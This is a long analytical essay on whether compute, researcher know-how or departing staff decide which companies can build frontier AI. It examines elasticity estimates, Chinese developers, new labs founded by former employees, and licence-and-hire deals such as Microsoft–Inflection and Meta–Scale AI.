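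At an elasticity of 0.1 the exponent is −9, so doubling the number of researchers shrinks their term from 1 to 0.002. The average is then 0.501, and raising it to the power −1/9 gives 1.08, a rise of only 8%. Hiring an unlimited number of researchers would reduce the term to zero and the average to 0.5, which also gives 1.08, so almost all of the possible gain comes from the first few extra researchers.

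| Elasticity | Output after doubling researchers | Output after hiring ten times as many | Value of one more researcher after doubling compute instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | +47% | 4.6 times | +16% |
| 1 | +41% | 3.2 times | +41% |
| 0.1 | +8% | +8% | +116% |

The relevant column for hiring is the last one. When the inputs are strong complements, a developer with twice the compute gains more than twice as much from an extra researcher and can afford to pay correspondingly more. When they are good substitutes, it gains only 16% more, and a competitor could easily make up the difference with shares or a more interesting job. So the claim that researchers follow compute is much more convincing if the elasticity of substitution is low.

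Even when the elasticity is low, compute decides who can build only if it is also scarcer than researchers. With equal weights, the formula treats the two inputs alike, so a developer with ample chips and too few researchers gains only 8% from doubling its chips. That may be why companies with huge data centres offer individual researchers so much money.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. They collected estimates of staff numbers, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, though the years they list for each company add up to only 25. They looked at how far each company shifted towards compute as chips became cheaper relative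 to researchers. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the latest ones. If the price of compute halves while frontier models grow tenfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size costs five times as much. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

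The same data thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson also treats it as a crux whether the important improvements show up in small models or only in large ones. Some improvements do transfer, which is why small trial runs are useful. But engineers who have seen a setting work at small scale and fail in the full run have reason to doubt that all improvements transfer.

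Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Their headcounts also include sales and administrative staff.

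They also report that their results stayed qualitatively similar across their checks, but this is not quite true of the first version. Its elasticity fell to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently. The second version's elasticity stayed near or below zero in most checks, but this is less impressive because all the checks use the weakest data.

Other evidence is indirect. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that complementary inputs are a reasonable guess for AI research because they are common elsewhere in the economy, but admitted that it knew of no good estimate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring what they achieve. A developer could run this experiment fairly cheaply,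 and the results would be far more informative than data from 27 company-years.

### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that labour comes from people. If AI can do a researcher's job, a developer can turn compute into labour. Whitfill and Wu write the total as H + AK/c, where H is human labour, K here is the compute available for running AI, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs. A developer with 1,000 researchers and 300,000 spare chips, at 100 chips for each AI researcher, would in effect have 4,000 researchers. If it then doubled A, it would have 7,000.

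This strengthens the compute view, because a competitor without chips is worse off whichever estimate is right. If labour substitutes well for compute, a developer with more chips can use them to produce more labour and keep improving. If it doesn't, extra labour soon stops helping, and progress depends on compute for experiments.

The exception is work that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which AI cannot yet perform. Making AI cheaper to run helps only with the tasks it already does, while making it more capable reduces the tasks left to people. If a project takes 100 days and AI can do 80 days' worth almost instantly, the project still takes 20. The people who do the remaining work become more valuable as the rest speeds up, and competition for the best researchers could get fiercer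 for a while. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names data and the compute for running AI researchers as other possible bottlenecks.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a split between observers who think fully automated AI research is coming and those who see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of earlier software tools. Developers also gave different accounts in late 2026 of how far this automation had gone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It concluded that AI was taking over some parts of the work while people stayed involved, and attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

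According to that report's code figures, summarised in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent progress. If AI sped up many steps without speeding up the whole process, that would explain part of the difference. His claim is harder to reconcile with no significant acceleration, unless a lot changed in six weeks.

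OpenAI's figures suggest something faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published how well 13 of its base models predicted a fixed sample of its code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki thought it conceivable that AI would set off a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as it already has in mathematics. That would put most of the change in the future, so he and Kavukcuoglu may be describing different stages.

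The curve alone doesn't show why it bent, because more chips, better ideas from people and better ideas from AI would all lower the error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thought a very large part of the acceleration in AI research came from using compute more efficiently. If so, know-how still matters a great deal. But if AI increasingly supplies the know-how, the developer that can run the most AI has the advantage.

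### Chinese developers

Chinese developers are the hardest case for the compute view to explain. Dozens of Chinese companies share just over 5% of the world's compute, about a million H100 equivalents, which is somewhat less than Anthropic alone used at the end of 2025. The best of them are only months behind the frontier, though none would be close to it if output simply tracked compute.

People who hold the compute view have some good replies. The 5% leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which could matter a lot for one developer even if it is small beside the world's total. Following also takes less compute than leading, because a developer that knows an approach works can skip most of the failed experiments that led to it. Training on American models' answers, as US agencies allege Chinese developers do, would save more. On this account, Chinese developers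 rely partly on experiments run on other companies' chips, and the remaining gap is what one would expect from a shortage of compute.

They have also found gains that depend less on a huge pretraining run. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on a combined index of tests still rose about half as fast (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) as those of the best open-weight models overall. Much of that gain probably came from reinforcement learning and other later training. These stages also need chips, sometimes many, so the result shows that there is more than one way to use compute, not that clever people can do without it.

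The Chinese case most undermines the idea that only a company with a million chips of its own can build a competitive model. It also fits poorly with the claim that hiring follows compute, since DeepSeek recruited able researchers in China while American companies had far more chips to offer them.

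## The view that people who leave spread the ability to build

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic. By November 2026 Anthropic's best model ranked above OpenAI's. People who think departures spread expertise see this as the usual way a serious competitor starts, and they doubt that buying teams or owning chips can keep the number of competitors small for long.

People who hold this view argue that a departure can copy the ability to build instead of just moving it. A company that sells a thousand chips has a thousand fewer, but when an engineer leaves, the old colleagues still know most of what the engineer knows, and the new ones can learn it. For a departure to spread the ability to build, the know-how has to be hard to get any other way, and people have to be able to use it in a new place. Enough of those who leave also have to join new or weaker companies, since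 a move from one leading developer to another spreads very little.

### Why documents are not enough

Some of the best evidence that know-how is hard to get without people comes from nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections, which suggested that tacit knowledge was crucial. MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised the history in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. They spent much of that time producing plutonium in a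 country the war had wrecked, so the four years overstate how much the missing know-how delayed them.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a clearer case because it had money, good physicists and all of Los Alamos's documents. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its first two tests failed, and that one did not bring down the tower that held the device. Even here, the failures may have another explanation, since Livermore's designers were trying unfamiliar materials and techniques.

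Britain's experience is evidence against the view that a few well-placed people can take all of a project's knowledge with them. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain also took longer to build one than the original project had. Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff, and no small group of them knew everything the others knew. This suggests that a team that leaves an AI company together takes much more knowledge with it than the same people would if they left one by one for different employers.

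There is also evidence that outsiders can make substantial progress without insiders. In the 1960s, Livermore asked three physicists who knew nothing about weapons to produce a credible bomb design using only public information, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. They succeeded, though they never had to build the bomb.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a weapons programme but makes it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. He also points out that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Similarly, software now decides when to roll back an AI training run after a loss spike. People who leave are therefore most valuable for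 their knowledge of the latest techniques, which nobody has yet turned into tools. A lead at the frontier can be as short as a few weeks, so saving a year of trial and error is very valuable.

### Engineers who moved between chip companies

Semiconductor engineers leave a trail when they change jobs, because they file patents and each patent lists earlier ones it builds on. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, used these citations to find out whether engineers who moved from the United States to Korea or Taiwan took know-how with them. They identified 28 engineers who had patented first in one place and then in the other. The 82 patents these engineers filed after moving cited 572 earlier patents. For each cited patent, the researchers picked a control, an uncited patent in the same technical class and from about the same date. If the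 engineers had brought nothing with them, their old employers should have owned about the same share of both groups. The test statistic was

t = (Pcit − Pcon) / √{[Pcit(1 − Pcit) + Pcon(1 − Pcon)] / n}

where Pcit is the old employers' share of the cited patents, Pcon is their share of the controls, and n is the number of citations. With invented shares of 10% and 4%, and 572 citations, t is about 4, and anything above about 2 is unlikely to be luck. The engineers did cite their old employers' patents significantly more often than the controls would predict. They also cited more patents from their old region, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

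The test is less certain than it looks, because the 572 citations came from only 28 people. Some may also be to the engineers' own earlier patents. Such citations would show that the engineers continued their work, but not necessarily that anyone in Korea learned from them.

The study's interviews are better evidence that the new employers learned. Samsung entered the memory-chip business in 1983, after Intel, Texas Instruments, NEC and Toshiba had refused to license their designs to it. Micron, then a start-up in financial trouble, agreed to license its design but was very reluctant to share important know-how. So Samsung recruited Korean engineers from IBM, Intel and other American companies, and opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley partly for those who didn't want to move. Competitors had predicted that Samsung would be unable to produce a 64K memory chip within three years. The laboratory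 mastered Micron's design and the production process in six months, and ten months later it had its own design for the next generation. In 1989, 14 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had worked abroad, and another 14 had graduate degrees from American universities.

Samsung also spent heavily. In 1987 its research budget was 12.6% of sales, and it paid about another 4% in royalties for other companies' technology. Korean companies sometimes paid the engineers they recruited three or four times what they paid their own chief executives. A poorer company could not have spent this much, so the case is almost as good a fit for the view that people follow money as for the view that they spread expertise.

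Job moves may also explain why know-how collects in certain places. Song and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Almeida and Kogut, who found that semiconductor know-how stayed local only in regions where engineers often changed employers but seldom moved away. These regions may have other things in common, such as strong universities, so job moves are probably only part of the cause.

In a companion paper, *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu found that an engineer was more likely to transfer know-how when the hiring company was less set in its technical habits, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the company's core area. A new company has few technical habits and little existing expertise. If the pattern holds in AI, an experienced researcher would teach a start-up more than they would teach a leading developer.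 The dispersal view depends on this.

### AI staff who changed employers

The evidence from AI itself is thinner. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. They counted anyone whose job title or description contained certain AI-related keywords as an AI worker, which gave about 1.2 million people, or 0.2% of the total. They then tracked AI workers' moves from nearly 16,000 previous employers to 2,189 public companies.

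For each company they calculated an "AI pool", the average share of AI workers at the places it hired from, weighted by how many of its hires came from each. A company that took three AI workers from a firm where 4% of staff worked on AI and one from a firm where 2% did would have a pool of 3.5%. They then compared companies' sales, holding materials, capital and labour constant.

The effect was small. A company with twice the AI pool had about 0.35% higher sales from the same inputs, or $3.5 million on sales of $1 billion. But AI workers are a tiny part of the workforce, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the benefit relative to the number of workers is two to three times what earlier studies found for ordinary IT staff.

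Successful companies may find it easier to recruit from AI-heavy firms. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect hiring but should not otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. The result held up, both in this test and in a second one based on hiring by the firms the workers came from. It is still hard to separate what people know from how good they are. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of IBM's patents, found that the quality of inventors' work affected their chances of being hired away. To the extent that companies gain from a recruit's talent, the old employer loses what the new one gains, so the ability to build has not spread.

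Wang and colleagues also report that nearly all the benefit came from hiring people who had worked at "flat" firms, those with few layers of management. They think people in such firms learn a wider range of things. But they measure flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of job levels, which is at most 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and 5 levels scores 10. Unless another part of the analysis corrects for size, the finding may mostly mean that hiring from large employers is beneficial.

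The study is reasonable evidence that ordinary companies get better at using AI when they hire people who have worked with it, but it doesn't cover frontier models. The hiring companies were all publicly traded, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, and higher sales don't show that a company can train a leading model.

### Companies founded by leavers

The founders of new AI companies are a more direct test. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) uses the industry term "neolabs" for companies that have set out to build advanced AI in the past two years, and veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic started many of them. The table lists some of the best known and two older companies that also began when people left a large developer.

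| Company and start | Founders and former employer | First major funding | Compute, or backing from a chip company | Among the leading developers in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and others, OpenAI | $124 million | Rents from Amazon, Google and others | Yes |
| Mistral AI, 2023 | Arthur Mensch, Google DeepMind; Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, Meta | €105 million | Rented at first, partly from CoreWeave | No |
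| Reflection AI, 2024 | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, Google DeepMind | $130 million | Nvidia is an investor | No |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy, OpenAI; Daniel Gross, an investor | $1 billion | Uses Google's chips | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Mira Murati and others, OpenAI | $2 billion | Nvidia is an investor | No |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | David Silver, Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | Rents from Google | No |
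| Discovery Loop, 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, Google | $1.2 billion | Alphabet invests and supplies compute | No |

One of the seven has reached the frontier. That is a poor rate, but some of them have had little time. Discovery Loop was four months old in December 2026, and Anthropic itself took two years to release its first model to the public and longer to catch up with OpenAI. The list also leaves out SpaceXAI, which would make it two out of eight. SpaceXAI began in 2023 as xAI, with Elon Musk's money and a founding team mostly from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft.

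Some of the others are trying to do something different. Ineffable is betting on reinforcement learning. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning it rejects large language models as the route to advanced AI. Thinking Machines' first product was a tool for customising other companies' open models.

Mistral is the clearest example of how much ability people can take with them when they leave, and of the limits to this. Two of its founders, Lample and Lacroix, had worked on Llama, Meta's family of open models, and the third, Mensch, had worked on DeepMind's research into how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. Five months after the company started, it released a model that outperformed a version of Llama nearly twice its size. It has kept releasing good models, but three years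 later it is still behind the leaders.

Discovery Loop may be the best-qualified group ever to leave a developer. Its founders include both co-leads of Gemini, Google's main family of models, according to Constantin (2026), *Google DeepMind shakeup*. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) describes how the team began building its own version-control system, distributed file system and cluster scheduler within days of the company's launch. Dean, the chief executive, and Ghemawat had built some of Google's best-known such systems, so they were redoing work they already understood. Dean says the 43-person team is at least ten times as productive per person as teams its members have seen elsewhere. He doesn't explain the measure, and the company hasn't yet released a model that outsiders can test.

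Anthropic's place at the frontier owes more to timing than to its founders' experience. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, the leading language model of its day, but the founders of Mistral, Thinking Machines and Discovery Loop also had frontier experience. In 2021 a training run like GPT-3's cost several million dollars, and Anthropic's first $124 million would have covered it many times over. Ineffable's $1.1 billion, which Kahn calls the largest seed round ever raised in Europe, would pay for less than a month of the compute that Anthropic now rents from SpaceX. Anthropic started when costs were low, and its investment and then its revenue grew fast enough for it to keep up as they rose.

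If that is right, know-how is necessary but no longer enough, and a team that leaves today needs much more money to do what Anthropic did. People who leave also don't usually start companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an estimate that 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Still, founders attract former colleagues. Four of the six people Ineffable brought in as "cofounders" in September had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

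### Renting from a former employer

Critics of the dispersal view can point out that these companies are less separate from the large firms than they look. Google supplies chips to four of the seven: Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable and Discovery Loop. Herzlich (2026), in *Google's Jeff Dean, chief scientist for 27 years, leaving*, reported that Alphabet, Google's owner, would invest in Dean's company and provide its computing capacity. Alphabet would therefore have a stake in what its former employees build there, and some of its investment may come back as payment for its data centres.

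Supporters of this view reply that a company can rent its chips and still decide for itself what to research, what to release and whom to compete with. Anthropic is good evidence for this, since it rents from Google and outranks it. Ineffable also relies on Google Cloud, but it is pursuing a quite different approach to AI from the one behind Gemini.

This reply works better for some companies than others. Anthropic has several suppliers and large revenues, so if one supplier raised its prices or withheld chips, Anthropic could eventually turn to the others. Ineffable had no product when it chose Google as its infrastructure partner in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). If Google needed its chips for itself, Ineffable would have to compete with much larger customers for chips elsewhere.

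## What the licence-and-hire deals did to the companies and the people

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large firm hires the people who run a start-up and leaves the company behind. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia made at least nine deals of this kind, or close to it, between March 2024 and June 2026. Alphabet did the opposite when Jeff Dean left Google to start Discovery Loop, investing in the company and letting him run it.

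Most buyers never published a price, so figures marked "reported" come from the press. The last column gives the job each start-up's leaders took and any later move.

| Deal | Price | Legal form | Who moved | The start-up since | The leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million (reported) | Non-exclusive licence and hiring | Almost all of about 70 staff | Independent; launched Pi Journeys in July 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman moved to lead Microsoft's frontier models in March 2026 |
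| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not disclosed | Licence and hiring | About 66% of staff | Said in 2024 that it would concentrate on AI agents | David Luan joined Amazon and left in early 2026 |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion (reported) | Non-exclusive licence and hiring | Both founders and part of the research team | Stayed a separate company | Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026 |
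| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | Not disclosed | Non-exclusive licence and hiring | Three founders and about a quarter of staff | Went on supplying robot software | Pieter Abbeel took over Amazon's frontier model research in December 2025 |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion (reported) | 49% stake and hiring | Chief executive and a small group | Lost major customers and cut jobs | Alexandr Wang joined Meta to lead its new AI laboratory |
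| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion (reported) | Non-exclusive licence and hiring | Two founders and research staff | Cognition bought what remained | Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen joined Google DeepMind |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion (reported) | Non-exclusive licence and hiring | About 80% of engineers | Kept its cloud service, under a new chief executive | Jonathan Ross and Sunny Madra joined Nvidia |
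| Google and Hume AI, January 2026 | Not disclosed | Licence and hiring | Chief executive and about seven engineers | Went on selling voice AI | Alan Cowen joined Google DeepMind |
| Nvidia and Essential AI, June 2026 | Not disclosed | Not public | The team behind the company | Unclear | Ashish Vaswani joined Nvidia |

### How many of them were rivals

Four of the nine start-ups trained general-purpose language models: Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Essential AI. If the deals removed any future frontier developers, they were among these four. The other five made robot software, labelled data, a coding assistant, chips and voice technology. They mattered to AI developers but weren't competing to build the best general model.

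Nobody can know how the four would have done on their own, but companies that stayed independent offer a rough comparison. Of the seven companies in the earlier table founded by people who left large developers, one reached the frontier. If each of the four start-ups had the same one-in-seven chance, the probability that at least one would have reached it is 1 − (6/7)⁴, or about 46%. This estimate is fragile, because it would be 74% if one more of the seven had succeeded. It also assumes that the start-ups that did these deals were as promising as the ones that didn't, and founders with excellent prospects are the most likely to refuse a deal.

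Some start-ups may never have meant to compete for long, in which case buying them doesn't remove a rival. *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, cites an account of start-ups that hire from the best AI programmes, publish research to build a reputation, raise modest sums and wait for a large firm to notice them.

Adept probably wasn't one of these, since it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build agents that could operate ordinary software. But when it announced the Amazon deal, Adept said its original plan would have required it to focus much of its attention on raising money for its models. That fits the view that compute and capital decide who can build. Amazon got a team that was already short of the money to continue, much as Microsoft had three months earlier.

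Windsurf's realistic alternative to Google's deal was a sale to OpenAI, which would also have ended its independence. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion, and Google made its own deal when that one fell through. Within days, Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, bought the product, took on the remaining employees and promised all of them a share of the proceeds. The number of independent coding companies fell by one, but Windsurf's customers kept the product.

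Groq is the clearest case of a lost competitor, though it competed in chips. Nvidia already dominated the market for chips that train AI. Groq designed chips for inference, which means running a finished model for users. The senators' letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cites a forecast that inference will be more than half of all AI computing by 2030. Most of the engineers who would have improved Groq's designs now work for Nvidia. The effect on frontier developers is indirect and could take years to appear in the price of compute.

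The Covariant and Hume AI deals were smaller and in narrower fields. The Essential AI deal may have been small too, because Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) treats it as part of the expected consolidation of start-ups. It is still notable because of Vaswani. He and Shazeer were among the eight researchers who wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most large language models.

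### Whether Inflection could have stayed at the frontier

Inflection was one of the best-funded AI start-ups of its time. Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, started it in March 2022 with the scientist Karén Simonyan and the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board. According to The Hindu, Inflection raised $225 million that May and another $1.3 billion in June 2023, partly from Microsoft and Nvidia. It planned to spend most of the second sum on a new model, which Suleyman said would use about three times the computing power OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4.

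Nine months later Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and almost all of their colleagues. It also made an offer to someone whom Inflection had offered a job but not yet employed, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, which read both companies' internal documents. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists four agreements that went with the job offers. Microsoft got a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claim over the hiring. Microsoft also increased Inflection's line of credit and promised Inflection some engineering help from the people Microsoft had just hired.

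The CMA blanked out the prices in its published decision, but American Action Forum puts them at $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue. Mascarenhas and Holmes of The Information reported that Inflection told investors they would get back all their money and more. The two payments total $650 million, less than half of the $1.5 billion Inflection had raised, so the company must have been counting on unspent cash or other money as well.

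There is a good case that Microsoft did not remove a serious rival. Microsoft regularly monitored other developers, but few of its internal documents mentioned Inflection. Competitors told the CMA that Inflection was one of many, or that they didn't know it well enough to judge. In February 2024 Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by web visits from the UK, well behind the ninth. Its traffic hardly grew in early 2024, while that of many competitors grew quickly. Inflection had built Pi to be emotionally intelligent, but several competitors said that their chatbots were also emotionally intelligent, or that other features mattered as much.

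Inflection's technology was better than its popularity suggested. The CMA accepted that Pi's general abilities were broadly comparable to those of many competitors, and Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection's model cost less to train and run than some of the leading ones. One competitor pointed out that the good test scores came from Inflection itself and covered only a few tests.

Visits to a chatbot are also a weak guide to who will build the best models. Anthropic now has the leading model, but in the CMA's data for February 2024 its chatbot, Claude, had between 0 and 5% of UK visits, the same band as Pi. The two could be told apart by March, when Claude's share had risen to between 5 and 10% and Pi's had not.

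The CMA concluded that Inflection was unlikely to become a close competitor to Microsoft. Because it counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's, Inflection would have had to compete closely with ChatGPT, which is a high bar. The CMA used the market as it was just before the deal as its comparison, because nobody had given it evidence for a different one. Other companies also offered no evidence about whether Inflection could have grown stronger. The finding is a reasonable judgement about two markets, chatbots and models for business customers, but it doesn't settle whether Inflection's team could have kept training models close to the frontier.

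Whether Inflection could have kept up would probably have depended on money. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 alone was more than four times everything Inflection had raised. Microsoft told the CMA that Pi had too few users for subscriptions to pay for new models, so Inflection would have needed several billion dollars more from investors. It might have got it. Two months after the Microsoft deal, Elon Musk's xAI raised $6 billion with a chatbot hardly more popular than Pi in the CMA's data, although xAI had Musk to attract investors. Without that kind of investment, Inflection would very likely have fallen behind by 2025.

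The people who moved from Inflection to Microsoft didn't start building frontier models there straight away. Microsoft (2024) announced that Suleyman and Simonyan would form a new organisation for its assistant, Copilot, and other consumer products. Twenty months later, after renegotiating its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman, as reported in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). In March 2026, according to GeekWire, Microsoft handed Copilot to another executive so that Suleyman could concentrate on frontier models. The team had also planned to build a consumer assistant at Inflection, and the CMA thought they were continuing that work at Microsoft, so keeping this capable team away from frontier work for almost two years may not be evidence for the hoarding theory.

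Inflection survived under a new chief executive, Sean White. Five months after the deal, it had fewer employees than the 50 to 70 it had in January. White said in Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) that the company was also limiting how much people could use Pi and had come close to withdrawing it from consumers. By March 2025 it was selling to businesses and putting less effort into pursuing superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). It has since returned to consumers on a small scale, introducing Pi Journeys in July 2026 to help people through different phases of life (Inflection AI, 2026). The deal ended Inflection's attempt to build frontier models, but that attempt was in trouble before Microsoft made its offer.

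### Why Noam Shazeer left Google twice

Shazeer joined Google in 2000. He later helped build LaMDA, an early chatbot, and left in 2021 because Google was slow to turn it into a product. He and Daniel De Freitas, who had also worked on LaMDA, then founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2024 Google brought both men back with part of their research team. According to Quartz (2026), the $2.7 billion deal gave Google non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology. Shazeer then co-led Gemini with Dean and Oriol Vinyals. On 17 June 2026, 22 months after he returned, he announced that he was joining OpenAI.

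Shazeer gave no reason for the move, so any explanation is inferred from his circumstances. In his post, quoted in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026), he called the decision difficult and praised both teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began.

Money may have been part of the reason Shazeer left. OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public that same month, and shares in a company about to list could rise much faster than Google's. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, doubts that money was the main reason, because Shazeer had probably already made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal. Kahn presumes that any period Shazeer had agreed to stay for had ended, which would help explain when he left, though not why.

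Frustration with Google fits the history better. Before his first departure, Shazeer is thought to have written an anonymous memo, later leaked, that called Google too bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse to win in AI. Current and former employees told Kahn that these criticisms were still valid in 2026. Google's defenders reply that a company with billions of users and large profits to protect can't take the risks a start-up can.

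Google was also behind. In June 2026 its best models were outside the top five in various rankings, and Shazeer had complained that Google was slow back when it was under much less pressure. According to Axios, the things top researchers weigh include a developer's prospects of leading the field, pay, compute, and whether they trust its leaders to use power responsibly. Compute probably mattered least to Shazeer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used similar amounts at the end of 2025, so he could expect plenty at either.

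Shazeer's move to Google's closest rival after 22 months weakens the claim that these deals take people out of competitors' reach. Google's $2.7 billion comes to about $120 million for each month he stayed, though it also paid for other things, including the licence and De Freitas, and Shazeer was widely credited with helping Gemini catch up with ChatGPT. American Action Forum argues that it is difficult to show that a deal hurts consumers when the hired employees are free to leave. This argument is weakened by the fact that Shazeer went from Character.AI to one leading developer and then to another, so his know-how stayed within the small group that already had it.

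Axios notes that departures can also lead to more departures. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google's share price fell more than 5% the following Monday, though other share prices were also falling around the world. Dean and Vinyals left that summer, so Google lost all three of Gemini's leaders in about two months. Even so, Google led Artificial Analysis' index in late October, until Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it in November.

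Character.AI was arguably a bigger loss to competition than Inflection. In the CMA's February 2024 data, it had between 5 and 10% of UK chatbot visits, behind only ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and ahead of Claude. It had found a market, but people came to play and chat with characters, so its popularity doesn't mean its model was especially good. After the deal, Character.AI said it would make more use of other companies' models alongside its own because so many good ones had become available. Those models would have been available without the Google deal, but the deal took away the people most able to resist relying more on them.

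### What Scale AI's customers did

Scale AI sold many frontier developers the work of writing, labelling and grading the examples they use in training. A company that does this work learns what its customers are trying to teach their models, and sometimes where those models are weak. The customers could accept this as long as Scale AI was independent. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company and hired Scale AI's chief executive, Wang.

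On 13 June, a day after Wang confirmed his move, Reuters reported that Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI and many other customers left too. In July Scale AI cut 200 full-time jobs, or 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Five months after the deal it was struggling with pay cuts and lost customers, and one investor compared it to a "gutted fish".

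Meta's competitors lost a neutral supplier, and many of the employees who stayed at Scale AI lost pay or their jobs, which fits Siegel Singh's complaint that these deals leave ordinary staff behind. But no frontier developer disappeared, and Scale AI's customers could use other suppliers. Mercor, which also supplies people to produce training data, has since grown quickly on business from the largest AI companies.

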